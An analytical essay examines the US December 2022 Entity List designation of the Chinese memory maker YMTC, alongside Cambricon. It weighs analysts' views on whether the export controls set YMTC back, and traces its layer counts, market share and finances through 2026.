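# YMTC's December 2022 Entity List designation as a test of chip export controls

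## What the December 2022 listing did to YMTC and Cambricon

Yangtze Memory Technologies Co. (YMTC) is China's leading maker of flash memory, the chips that store data in phones, solid-state drives and servers. On 16 December 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, added the company to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports of US-controlled items need a licence. The same rule listed Cambricon, a Chinese designer of artificial intelligence (AI) chips, on different grounds and with a wider restriction. Analysts have since treated YMTC as a test of whether the United States can hold back a Chinese chipmaker by cutting off its supplies. The test involves three separate questions, all of which depend on what the law cut off and when: whether YMTC suffered, whether it stopped advancing, and whether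 the controls caused either outcome.

### Flash memory and the two companies

A NAND flash chip stores data as electric charge trapped in cells, which hold the charge when the power is off. Until the mid-2010s, most manufacturers raised capacity by shrinking the cells on a flat surface. They now stack cells vertically. A factory deposits a tall stack of thin films, etches billions of narrow holes through it, and lines each hole with materials that trap charge, so that a cell forms at every level. The number of levels is the chip's layer count, and more layers usually mean more data per unit of area. Taller stacks need deeper holes, which are harder to etch cleanly. Progress in NAND therefore depends heavily on deposition and etching machines, and American companies are among the main suppliers of both.

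A memory chip also needs logic circuits to read, write and erase the cells. Manufacturers have usually built these on the same wafer as the cells, beside or beneath them, where the heat of making the stack can damage the transistors. YMTC's Xtacking method puts the cells on one wafer and the circuits on another, then bonds the two face to face, joining millions of metal contacts in a single step. This lets YMTC use the manufacturing process that suits each wafer and give the cells more of the chip's area. But it requires a second wafer, and the bonding needs very flat surfaces and precise alignment.

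YMTC was founded in Wuhan in 2016 with state money, and by late 2022 it had a 232-layer chip. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded Cambricon, also in 2016, to design AI processors. Unlike YMTC, Cambricon owns no factory and pays other companies to make its chips, and this difference greatly affected what the two listings did.

### The October 2022 rule and the Unverified List

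The first legal step set technical thresholds for chip factories in China rather than singling out any memory company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which began to take effect on 7 October, set the threshold for NAND at 128 layers or more, with separate thresholds for logic chips and for DRAM, the working memory of computers. Anyone who knows that an item will be used to develop or produce chips at a factory that meets one of these thresholds needs a licence to send it, even if the item is otherwise uncontrolled. The test applies to the factory rather than the individual machine, so equipment meant for an older 64-layer product also needs a licence if the same facility makes 128-layer chips.

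BIS said it would presume denial of licences for Chinese-owned factories. It would judge applications case by case for plants owned by companies from the United States and a group of friendly countries, which gave a plant like Samsung's NAND factory in Xi'an a better chance of getting a licence.

A second provision, in force from 12 October, required "US persons", a legal term that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before shipping, helping to ship or servicing items for these factories, even when the items fell outside US export law. An American engineer, for example, could no longer maintain a Japanese machine at a 128-layer plant without a licence. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research had made it too difficult to tell which items would serve a military purpose, so it required a licence even where the precise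 end use was unknown.

On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also put YMTC and 30 other Chinese organisations on its Unverified List. *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) explains that the list is for parties whose legitimacy and reliability officials could not confirm through an end-use check, an inspection of who is receiving American goods and for what purpose. The consequences are fairly mild. Exporters can no longer use licence exceptions (standing permissions to ship without applying), must file electronic export records, and must get a signed statement from the listed party before sending goods that need no licence. BIS attributed the failed checks to reasons outside the US government's control, which can include the host government not scheduling them.

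However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a new policy in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). If a company's government stalled a check for 60 days, BIS could add the company to the Unverified List and, after a further 60-day process, move it to the stricter Entity List. Members of Congress had already spent months urging BIS to put YMTC on the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022).

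Sixty days from 7 October ended in early December, and the Entity List rule followed within two weeks. BIS said it was adding YMTC "for reasons not related to the prevention of an end-use check", so the end of the 60 days was not the legal ground for the listing. It removed YMTC from the Unverified List at the same time only because its policy is not to keep a company on both lists.

### How the Entity List works

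A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List. To add an organisation, it needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add an entry by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

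The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) added 36 entities, 35 in China and one, YMTC's subsidiary, in Japan. Twenty-one also received "footnote 4", which extends the licence requirement to many goods made abroad with American technology. The bureau's accompanying announcement, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), groups the 36 entities by the reason for listing them.

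| Ground for listing | Entities | Footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Military modernisation: AI chip companies and related institutes | 21, ten of them Cambricon companies | Yes |
| Military modernisation: acquiring or trying to acquire US-origin items | 2, including the lithography company Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment | No |
| Military modernisation: ties to hypersonic weapons, missiles and similar work | 7 | No |
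| Risk of diversion to companies already listed | 4: YMTC, its Japanese subsidiary, Hefei Core Storage Electronic and PXW Semiconductor | No |
| Human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and procurement for Iran's Revolutionary Guard | 1 | No |
| Illegal exports to Iran for drones and missiles | 1 | No |

Suppliers need a licence to send any of the 36 "all items subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). The phrase covers goods, software and technology in the United States, American products anywhere, and foreign products containing more than a set share of controlled American content, normally 25 percent for China. It includes ordinary items that could otherwise go to China freely. The requirement applies whenever the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the final user, so selling through a distributor does not avoid it.

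BIS reviews the applications under a presumption of denial, which means officials start from refusal and the applicant has to give them a strong reason to approve. This is slightly less strict than an absolute ban. The same rule imposed a stricter "policy of denial", with an allowance for food and medicine, on a Chinese research institute and one of its subordinate companies for supplying Russia. In practice the difference may be small, and Alper (2022), in *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector*, described the licence that YMTC's suppliers would need as difficult to obtain.

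YMTC's most advanced production already faced much of this restriction, because the October rule had imposed a presumption of denial on supplies to any Chinese-owned factory making NAND with 128 layers or more. The December listing extended the restriction to the whole company, regardless of how many layers its products had or what the supplied item was for. This overlap makes YMTC a difficult test of the Entity List. The two measures began ten weeks apart and both restricted YMTC's supplies, so a fall in equipment deliveries or output after 2022 cannot by itself show how much the listing contributed.

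The listing restricts sales to YMTC, not purchases from it. It requires a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers in which YMTC is a recipient or user, so a foreign phone maker does not need one to order finished memory chips. It would need one to send YMTC controlled technical data to help design the chips. The Entity List therefore did not require Apple to drop its planned purchase of YMTC memory in 2022. Other measures do limit buying. TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) notes that YMTC is on the Defense Department's June 2026 list of Chinese military companies, and that a procurement ban tied to that list took effect on 30 June. The ban applies to defence contractors and their suppliers, not to consumers or private companies in general.

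### Diversion and military modernisation

BIS listed YMTC for "posing a significant risk of becoming involved" in activities against US interests. It was specifically concerned about diversion to companies already on the Entity List, including Huawei, the telecoms and smartphone company, and Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras. BIS was judging future risk and did not state that YMTC had diverted anything.

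It is also not quite clear what YMTC might divert. Alper reported a fear that it would pass American technology to the two companies. The BIS announcement refers instead to diversion of items that the listed companies produce, which for YMTC would mean its memory chips ending up in Huawei's products. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, leaned towards the second version, citing unnamed sources who placed YMTC and PXW in Huawei's chip supply chain. The two problems would need different remedies. Licensing exports to YMTC gives officials a direct check on American equipment that it might pass on, but affects its chip sales to Huawei only indirectly, by making the chips harder to produce.

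The accusation against Cambricon was more direct. BIS found that the 21 AI chip entities, including Cambricon, had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and that they belonged to, or had close ties with, government organisations that support the Chinese military. The group also includes several units of a state defence-electronics conglomerate, and the published rule contains no evidence specific to Cambricon.

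The practical difference is footnote 4. BIS had created this designation in October 2022 because many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States. It first applied the designation to 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including national supercomputing centres. The footnote 4 rule covers an item made abroad if two conditions are met. First, the item must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, the seller must know that a footnote 4 company is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into something that such a company makes, buys or orders.

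Suppose Cambricon sends a chip design to a contract manufacturer in Taiwan. The factory uses machines built with American technology, which meets the first condition, and Cambricon has ordered the chip, which meets the second. The manufacturer therefore needs a US licence, which BIS refuses by default. Cambricon has no factory of its own, so it depends on contract manufacturers to make its chips.

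By contrast, a Japanese company could build a deposition machine in Japan with little American content and sell it to YMTC without the December listing covering the sale. The limits on US persons could still keep American staff from installing or repairing the machine, but the company could ship it. If YMTC's listing had carried footnote 4, many such machines would have needed a licence.

The stated ground for listing YMTC does not concern its technical progress or layer counts, but officials described the December package in broader terms. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, presented it as building on the October rule to restrict China's use of AI, advanced computing and "other powerful, commercially available technologies" for military modernisation and human rights abuses. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, said the additions would help to "decisively restrict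 access to advanced technologies". BIS had gone further in the October rule, writing that the ability to make such advanced chips within China would itself be contrary to US interests.

So anyone who judges the YMTC case by its layer counts is mostly judging the October rule and these wider aims. To judge the listing on the narrower ground given in the Federal Register, one would need to know whether American technology or YMTC's chips kept reaching Huawei and Hikvision.

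### Changes after 2022

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its chip controls again but did not change YMTC's entry. Its *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 entities and revised 14 existing Chinese entries. Sixteen of these received a new footnote 5, which applies a foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024) says the sixteen include affiliates of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, as well as PXW, which BIS had listed in 2022 for the same kind of diversion risk as YMTC. YMTC received neither footnote 4 nor footnote 5, and in August 2025 its entry still had the terms of December 2022.

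A companion rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), also created countrywide controls on certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment going to China. These apply to shipments to YMTC regardless of what the company's Entity List entry contains. BIS exempted exports from a number of countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, where several of the most important toolmakers outside the United States are based.

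In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would extend Entity List restrictions to unlisted companies if listed companies together owned at least half of them. Cleary Gottlieb's *US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists to Reach Affiliates* points out that an owner's footnote could also apply to its subsidiary, so a new Cambricon subsidiary might face the foreign direct product rule, while a YMTC subsidiary would face only the ordinary restrictions. BIS suspended the rule that November, initially for a year.

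## Three readings of the YMTC case

Most analysts who have written about YMTC agree that losing American machines and engineers hurt it, but they disagree about how long the harm lasted and whether it justified the cost to American suppliers. Some see the case as evidence that export controls can set back a leading company. Others argue that the controls mainly pushed Chinese factories to buy Chinese machines. A third view is that the United States never properly tested its power over YMTC, because the company could still buy from Japan and the Netherlands. These views overlap, and the analyst Gregory Allen has supplied arguments for more than one.

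### A setback of uncertain length

Allen studies chip controls at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and previously worked on AI policy at the Defense Department. In May 2023, five months after the listing, he wrote in CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* that YMTC, SMIC and two other Chinese companies had been "set back years". He attributed the setback to the October 2022 rule and did not separate the effect of the December listing.

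Allen noted that a chip factory needs a complete set of machines. Before October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could improve one kind of machine at a time while factories imported the rest. Under the controls, he argued, China would have to master every kind at once, with little foreign advice, before it could make advanced chips. He also expected losing foreign customers to hurt YMTC. Apple cancelled its planned order after the controls, and Allen believed demanding foreign buyers had helped chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan improve.

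He had less evidence about YMTC itself. Shares in its South Korean rivals, Samsung and SK Hynix, rose in the days after the October rule, but that only shows what investors expected.

By October 2023 one of his four examples had failed. Huawei had launched a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, and Allen acknowledged in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* that SMIC's technology had moved forward. He still thought YMTC had gone backwards. He wrote that it had abandoned plans for a 232-layer product, "perhaps only temporarily".

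In the same paper he called YMTC "the clearest test case" of unilateral US controls on Chinese chipmakers, because its ban was much stricter than SMIC's. For SMIC, officials presumed they would deny licences only for items "uniquely required" to make the most advanced chips, a limit that YMTC's entry did not contain. Almost every machine that can make those chips can also make older ones, so SMIC's suppliers could truthfully say that their products were not uniquely required. Officials approved 188 licences for these suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021.

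However, Allen overstated the ban when he wrote that any equipment YMTC bought after December 2022 would have broken US law unless Washington had licensed it. The listing lacked footnote 4, so it did not cover many foreign-made machines. Allen's paper, which named YMTC as the test case, also cited press reports that Dutch and Japanese machines, subsidies, older American equipment and better Chinese tools were helping the company restart advanced production.

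Allen's later statements are more cautious. In November 2024 he wrote in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that controls had "meaningfully reversed progress" in NAND, but that how long the setback lasted would depend on many factors. He repeated this judgement almost word for word in his December 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen 2025), and called the implementation of US chip policy "flawed". The newer claim is easier to defend than the one from May 2023 but harder to test, because it would fit a company that recovered within a year as well as one that never caught up.

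Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave the House a similar verdict twelve days before Allen testified. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) argued that the controls were working "but not well enough". His evidence of success was that China's best logic chip factories went from two generations behind the leaders in 2019 to three by 2025, and still could not make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres in large numbers. He offered no similar measure for NAND, so his testimony gives little direct support to the claim that YMTC fell behind.

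### Localisation and lost sales

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026) that the controls' main effect has been to speed up localisation, the replacement of foreign equipment, parts and materials with Chinese ones. For decades the Chinese government had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips and machines, with disappointing results, because the foreign products were generally better. The controls gave buyers their own reason to switch, since Washington might cut off a foreign supplier at any time.

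They estimate that Chinese companies supplied 10 to 15 percent of the chipmaking equipment sold in China before the controls tightened, and that this share rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025. In etching and thin-film deposition, the steps that matter most for NAND, it reached 40 percent. They do not discuss YMTC, and they think much of the growth came from equipment for older kinds of chips, so the figures do not show that Chinese machines can produce YMTC's tallest stacks.

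Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, applies the argument directly to YMTC. In American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (2024), he reported that equipment from Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, had replaced many American machines at restricted factories, including YMTC's. In the same journal's *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), he called the controls "rocket fuel" for Chinese toolmakers. He predicted that by 2028 every new Chinese factory would be able to run with half its tools made in China, even without government support.

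Triolo explains in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026), an essay for the Asia Society, that a factory that cannot buy American tools becomes an "incubator" where Chinese toolmakers can develop their machines in real production. He argues that memory is a good place to start because it is easier to make than logic chips and does not need the most advanced lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns. Toolmakers can then use what they learn from making memory to improve machines for logic chips.

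Allen had described the same learning problem in his May 2023 CSIS paper but expected the opposite result. Toolmakers need production experience to improve, but factories do not want to install unreliable machines. Allen thought the controls would not free Chinese toolmakers from this problem, because they could not sell a full set of advanced machines and would still face foreign competitors that could legally keep selling equipment for older chips.

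YMTC does not fit this prediction well. Losing its American suppliers gave it a strong reason to try a Chinese etching machine, and it could still buy from other countries the equipment that Chinese companies could not yet make. A single good Chinese machine was therefore useful to YMTC long before China could supply the whole factory.

The localisation argument also holds that the controls harm American companies. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, written after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, warned that lost sales in China would leave American toolmakers less money for research. Triolo adds that the toolmakers had to withdraw their American staff from YMTC and other factories immediately, while Dutch and Japanese companies could keep people on site until their contracts ended.

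Sales figures complicate this argument. Allen found in his 2024 CSIS paper that the three largest US toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). He thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before further controls, in which case the boom would not last. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell note that toolmakers told CSIS their Chinese sales would have grown considerably faster if factories had not been designing out American equipment. Total sales can rise while American companies lose particular customers such as YMTC.

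Triolo wants Washington to lift all its controls on memory and reconsider YMTC's listing. He regards the official reason for the listing as almost circular, because BIS restricted YMTC to stop it from supplying Huawei, another restricted company, with memory for consumer devices that no one had identified as a security threat. But he accepts that the controls hurt YMTC. In 2024 he described it as "hobbled" by a lack of cutting-edge tools, though still able to make usable memory, and in his 2026 Asia Society essay he blamed the controls for slowing its progress and expansion during a global memory boom. Triolo and Allen agree that the controls set YMTC back, and disagree mainly about what was given up to do so.

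Allen responds to the localisation argument by arguing that China wanted its own chip equipment long before the controls. A 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025, a national industrial plan, set a target of 30 percent localisation for fairly advanced chipmaking equipment before 2025. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls. China also came to dominate solar cells and advanced quickly in electric cars, although the United States did not restrict exports of equipment for making solar cells and Tesla actively helped build up Chinese car suppliers. Allen thinks the difficulty of a technology predicts China's progress better than whether the United States has restricted it.

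Allen accepts that the controls made China want localisation more, but argues that this does not mean localisation happened faster, because the controls also denied Chinese toolmakers American parts and expertise. Research spending at eight of these toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though growth slowed somewhat after 2021. Allen says this pattern fits his explanation but does not prove it.

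Triolo disputes the history, calling the 2015 targets "wildly unrealistic" and saying that Chinese chip companies largely ignored them. He argues that without the controls, factories competing at the leading edge would have remained reluctant to use inferior Chinese tools.

YMTC's behaviour does not settle the dispute. It began trying to replace American suppliers in 2019, before any significant US controls applied to it, and Allen cites this as evidence for his side. But the United States had already shown that it was willing to cut off Chinese technology companies when it restricted ZTE, a telecoms company, and Fujian Jinhua, another memory maker, in 2018. Allen himself says that YMTC acted because it feared future controls.

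The comparison with solar cells and electric cars shows that China can advance quickly without controls, but not how quickly its chip toolmakers would have advanced without them. Timing is another problem for Allen's argument. He put the Chinese share of the domestic equipment market at 9.6 percent in 2023 and cited another estimate of 15 percent. Estimation methods differ, but if the later figures are right, most of the growth came after the period his data cover.

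### An incomplete test

Allen also provides much of the evidence that YMTC never faced a full cut-off. Japan's controls took effect in late July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, and until the end of the year Dutch companies could still complete deliveries they already had licences for. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from those two countries. These are national figures, so they do not show how much YMTC bought.

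The allied controls were also narrower than the American ones. According to McGuire, the United States restricts all machines for advanced Chinese factories, while Japan and the Netherlands restrict only certain ones and mostly allow their companies to service equipment there. McGuire cites a congressional investigation into the two largest foreign toolmakers, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. It found that between 2022 and 2024 their total revenue from China grew by half, but they more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American companies could not freely supply.

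Even identical lists of restricted machines might leave gaps, because in 2023 neither country had an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or the limits on US persons. Allen compares this with Japan's 2019 controls on sending chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese suppliers responded by legally moving some production to South Korean subsidiaries and joint ventures.

The evidence of poor enforcement is weaker. One anonymous industry expert told Allen that the Commerce Department had failed to identify all the shell companies and partners supplying YMTC with American technology, but Allen still listed illegal supplies to YMTC as an open question.

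McGuire told the House that YMTC was among the top thirty customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker from 2022 to 2024. YMTC was not listed until December 2022, so the ranking alone cannot show illegal sales. He also said that unlisted YMTC affiliates were helping it get restricted equipment, and that XMC, a listed subsidiary, could still receive equipment because its licence terms were looser.

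Whether these gaps undermine the test depends on what it is meant to measure. Allen called YMTC a test of *unilateral* controls. If the test measures what the United States can achieve alone, sales from Japan and the Netherlands are part of the result. They make the test incomplete only if it is meant to measure what the United States and its allies could achieve together.

People who favour controls respond to the incomplete test by calling for stricter ones. Allen argues that half measures bring most of the drawbacks of strict controls, including Chinese investment in replacements, but few of the benefits. McGuire recommends China-wide restrictions on all equipment that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for all advanced chips. He would also apply US rules to allied equipment until the allies match American controls. As evidence that this could work, he notes that American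 toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted factories in the three months after Washington extended its controls abroad in December 2024. That shows a change in suppliers' behaviour, but it doesn't show that Chinese factories produced less.

The same gaps can be a reason to abandon the controls if no government is likely to close them. According to Triolo, Japan and the Netherlands had not expected Washington to include memory and did not want to join an agreement that openly aimed to contain China. McGuire concedes that large differences remain after years of negotiation. Triolo also argues that further pressure has become more dangerous, because China responded to US controls by requiring licences to export rare earths, which American weapons makers need. On this view, the YMTC case shows how controls work under real political conditions, and stricter controls may never exist.

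The case for controls could also become impossible to disprove if people attribute every Chinese advance to a loophole. To avoid this, supporters would need to say in advance what they expect stricter controls to do to YMTC, and by when.

Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating controls that fail to achieve all their aims as "strategically useless", two categories that Allen distinguished in his October 2023 CSIS paper. He was writing about SMIC and Huawei, but the distinction applies equally to YMTC. Even if YMTC still makes advanced chips, the controls may have made it slower, smaller or less profitable. But proof of a delay would not be enough to justify the policy, since the delay might not be worth the lost sales and stronger Chinese competitors.

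### Where the readings part

One dispute is about how far YMTC fell behind where it would otherwise have been. This cannot be judged from new products alone, because a company can improve every year and still be behind where it would have been. Allen's claim that YMTC was "set back years" requires an estimate of that difference, which he does not give. The estimate could be based on competitors' progress or on YMTC's plans from before October 2022, although companies also miss their plans for ordinary reasons.

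The analysts also disagree about what kept YMTC going. Triolo says it has worked without American tools since 2022 and emphasises Chinese replacements, while McGuire emphasises foreign suppliers and loopholes. If YMTC depends on Japanese machines or smuggled American parts, stricter controls could still do serious damage. If it depends mainly on Chinese machines, stricter controls would mostly reduce foreign companies' sales. If heavy state support kept it going, the case would be harder to interpret. YMTC would have survived at a high price, which Allen might count as a partial success because he thinks controls should make China's goals "as expensive and complicated as possible".

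Finally, it is unclear how far the YMTC case applies to other chips. Memory makers do not need the most advanced lithography machines, which only ASML makes and China cannot buy. If Triolo is right that memory is easier to localise, YMTC could recover while China's logic chipmakers remain stuck. But he also points out that memory makers cannot fall back on older products as logic chipmakers can, because they sell a commodity they must constantly improve. The same controls might therefore do more commercial damage to a memory company in the short term, even if it finds replacement machines sooner.

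## YMTC's technology, sales and customers since the listing

YMTC had nearly caught up with the leading memory makers in layer count when the controls arrived. By August 2026 it was at least 21 months behind. Its commercial results are stronger. YMTC ships more storage than any company except Samsung and SK Hynix, and its parent earned more in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous two years combined. But a worldwide memory shortage produced most of that profit, so the accounts are a poor guide to YMTC's technology.

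### Layers and density

YMTC announced its 232-layer chip in August 2022, about a week after Micron, the largest American memory maker, said it had started volume production of its own 232-layer chip. SK Hynix announced a 238-layer chip that August but did not mass-produce it until 2023. Samsung began making a 236-layer chip in November, while the newest design from Kioxia, a Japanese manufacturer, had 162 layers. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, reported in November that YMTC's chip had reached the market. So YMTC was at or near the front of the industry a month before BIS listed it.

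In October 2023 TechInsights found a 232-layer YMTC chip that stored four bits in each cell instead of the usual three. It held 19.8 gigabits per square millimetre, then an industry record. Allen wrote that month that YMTC had abandoned its 232-layer plans, perhaps temporarily. The teardown weakens his claim but does not disprove it, because taking a chip apart cannot show how many YMTC was making, how many it had to throw away, or whether it was relying on machines installed before the controls.

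YMTC began shipping its next generation of memory chips in early 2025 without announcing it. The new chip had 294 layers, of which 232 stored data and the rest served mainly as switches and buffers. Counterpoint Research's *Server-Led eSSDs Hit 48% of NAND Shipments; YMTC Enters Global Top Three* (2026) reports that by August 2026 YMTC was mass-producing a 267-layer chip and developing one with more than 300 layers. According to earlier reports, the 267-layer chip was already in mass production by September 2025.

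The table compares the dates at which YMTC and a leading rival reached each height.

| Layers | Leading rival | YMTC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Samsung, 2017 | Mass production by September 2019 | About two years |
| 128 | SK Hynix, June 2019 | Announced April 2020, ready for volume production September 2021 | 10 to 27 months |
| 232 | Micron, July 2022 | Announced August 2022, on the market by November | One to four months |
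| 267 | Samsung (about 290 layers), April 2024 | Mass production by September 2025 | About 17 months |
| Over 300 | SK Hynix (321 layers), November 2024 | Still in development in August 2026 | At least 21 months |

YMTC gained on the leaders until 2022 and then lost ground, as one would expect if losing American etching and deposition machines had held it back. If YMTC would otherwise have kept pace with the leaders, the controls set it back roughly one and a half to two years in layer count.

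But YMTC might have fallen behind even without the controls. It had struggled with a new generation before any of them existed, when only 30 to 40 percent of the chips from its first 128-layer production runs in 2020 and 2021 worked. The 17-month figure is also uncertain, because companies and analysts count layers differently. If the 267-layer chip is the early 2025 chip under another count, the lag at that layer count falls to about ten months. Kioxia, which faced no American controls, was making chips with 218 layers in early 2025, fewer than YMTC's 232, so a low layer count alone does not show that the controls harmed a company.

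YMTC did better on density. Its early 2025 chip stored three bits per cell and held more than 20 gigabits per square millimetre, about the same as SK Hynix's 321-layer chip. The 2023 record of 19.8 gigabits was set with four bits per cell, which required about 5 billion cells per square millimetre. Storing 20 gigabits at three bits per cell requires about 6.7 billion, so YMTC had fitted about a third more cells into the same area without adding data-storing layers.

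In early 2025 YMTC was close to what its rivals were selling, but behind what they were preparing to sell next. In February 2024 Samsung engineers had described a 280-layer chip with four bits per cell and a density of 28.5 gigabits per square millimetre, 44 percent higher than YMTC's record. A year later they presented a chip with three bits per cell, more than 400 layers and a density of 28 gigabits per square millimetre.

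Samsung's 400-layer design bonds two wafers together, as YMTC has done since 2018. Several outlets reported in February 2025 that Samsung would use YMTC's patents to make it. CFi.CN's *长江存储科创板IPO已受理* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the parent company's share prospectus, mentions a 2025 cross-licensing agreement with unnamed leading foreign manufacturers. Foreign competitors evidently valued some of YMTC's technology more than two years after the listing.

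### The damage in 2023

In February 2023 YMTC reportedly laid off about 10 percent of its workforce, cancelled equipment orders and delayed its expansion. Reports attributed these steps to both American restrictions and weak demand. The restrictions included the October 2022 rule as well as the listing, and memory prices were collapsing at the same time.

Micron faced the same slump without the controls. In December 2022 it announced that it too would cut about 10 percent of its staff, and it lost $5.8 billion on sales of $15.5 billion in the financial year that ended in August 2023. Job cuts on YMTC's scale were therefore possible without export controls.

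YMTC's parent did much worse relative to its size. According to CFi.CN, it lost more than 19.1 billion yuan in 2023, more than its entire revenue. About 11.4 billion yuan of that came from writing down the value of unsold stock, which a company must do when it expects to sell goods for less than they cost. Falling prices can explain those write-downs. The cause of the remaining loss is harder to identify, because YMTC was a young company with expensive new factories and no other large business to support it.

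The parent also reported using 94 percent of its production capacity in 2023, according to *长存控股第一季度净利润超300亿元，研发费用率低于行业均值* (郑, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Losing American engineers evidently did not shut down the existing lines. Any lasting damage from the controls that year was probably to lines that YMTC had not yet built.

YMTC's earlier plans offer a rough way to measure how much the controls slowed its growth. In 2021 it was planning a second factory that would raise its total capacity to 200,000 wafers a month, or 2.4 million a year. Industry estimates in NewKerala's *China's YMTC Nears Top 3 in NAND Market, Korean Giants Shift Strategy* put its output at 1.29 million wafers in 2024, 1.77 million in 2025 and nearly 2 million in 2026. The 2026 figure, four years after the October rule, is about a sixth below the planned capacity. But news agencies had reported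 in January 2022 that YMTC was scrapping a second factory because its parent at the time, Tsinghua Unigroup, was in financial trouble, so some of the shortfall might have happened without the controls.

Of YMTC's setbacks, the cancelled equipment orders are the most likely to have come from the controls, though the October rule could have caused them without the listing.

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, forecast in December 2022 that YMTC might leave the 3D NAND market by 2024. YMTC stayed in the market, though it took longer to reach the next layer counts. In 2024 its parent more than doubled its revenue and made a profit of 6.8 billion yuan. By the first quarter of 2026 the company ranked third in the world by both sales and shipments, according to TrendForce data cited in the parent's prospectus.

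### Market share and the memory boom

Counterpoint Research estimated that YMTC shipped 14 percent of the world's NAND storage capacity in the second quarter of 2026. It ranked third by capacity shipped but only fifth by revenue.

In the third quarter YMTC kept both positions, with 16 percent of bits and 13 percent of revenue, according to *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026). *中 YMTC, 낸드 출하량 2분기 연속 3위…매출은 5위 그쳐* (이, 2026), a report for the South Korean newspaper ETNews, puts YMTC's shipment growth for the quarter at 2 percent and notes that its share slipped. Because the whole market grew by 6 percent, YMTC's second-quarter share of bits must have been nearer 17 percent on the new figures than the 14 percent first reported, which suggests that Counterpoint had revised its earlier estimate.

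YMTC gained market share between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Its shipments rose by about 50 percent, the fastest growth among the six largest suppliers, while the market grew by 14 percent.

YMTC ranks lower by revenue than by bits because it earned roughly a fifth less per bit than the industry average. Samsung, with 24 percent of bits and 28 percent of revenue, earned about a sixth more than average. Counterpoint attributes YMTC's lower revenue rank mainly to its product mix. Data-centre drives sell at high prices and took 48 percent of all NAND bits in the second quarter, up from 26 percent a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time* reports that nearly all of YMTC's output goes into consumer products.

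That may reflect politics as well as technology. YMTC's parent acknowledged in the prospectus that geopolitical barriers limit its foreign sales, and American cloud companies, among the largest buyers of data-centre drives, have obvious reasons to avoid YMTC. YMTC planned to sell more of these drives in the second half of 2026, but its revenue rank had not improved by the third quarter.

YMTC's parent gave the fullest account of its finances in the prospectus it filed in August 2026. The figures cover the whole group, but YMTC brings in more than 90 percent of the revenue.

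| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billion yuan) | 18.7 | 45.2 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
| Net profit (billion yuan) | −19.2 | 6.8 | 14.2 | 33.4 |
| Gross margin | 5.5% | Not given here | 35.3% | 76.8% |
| Research spending as a share of revenue | 23% | 9.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% |

The DIGITIMES article *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026) gives YMTC's first-quarter revenue as 47.042 billion yuan (about $7 billion) and its net profit as 33.379 billion yuan (about $5 billion). Both figures match the prospectus exactly.

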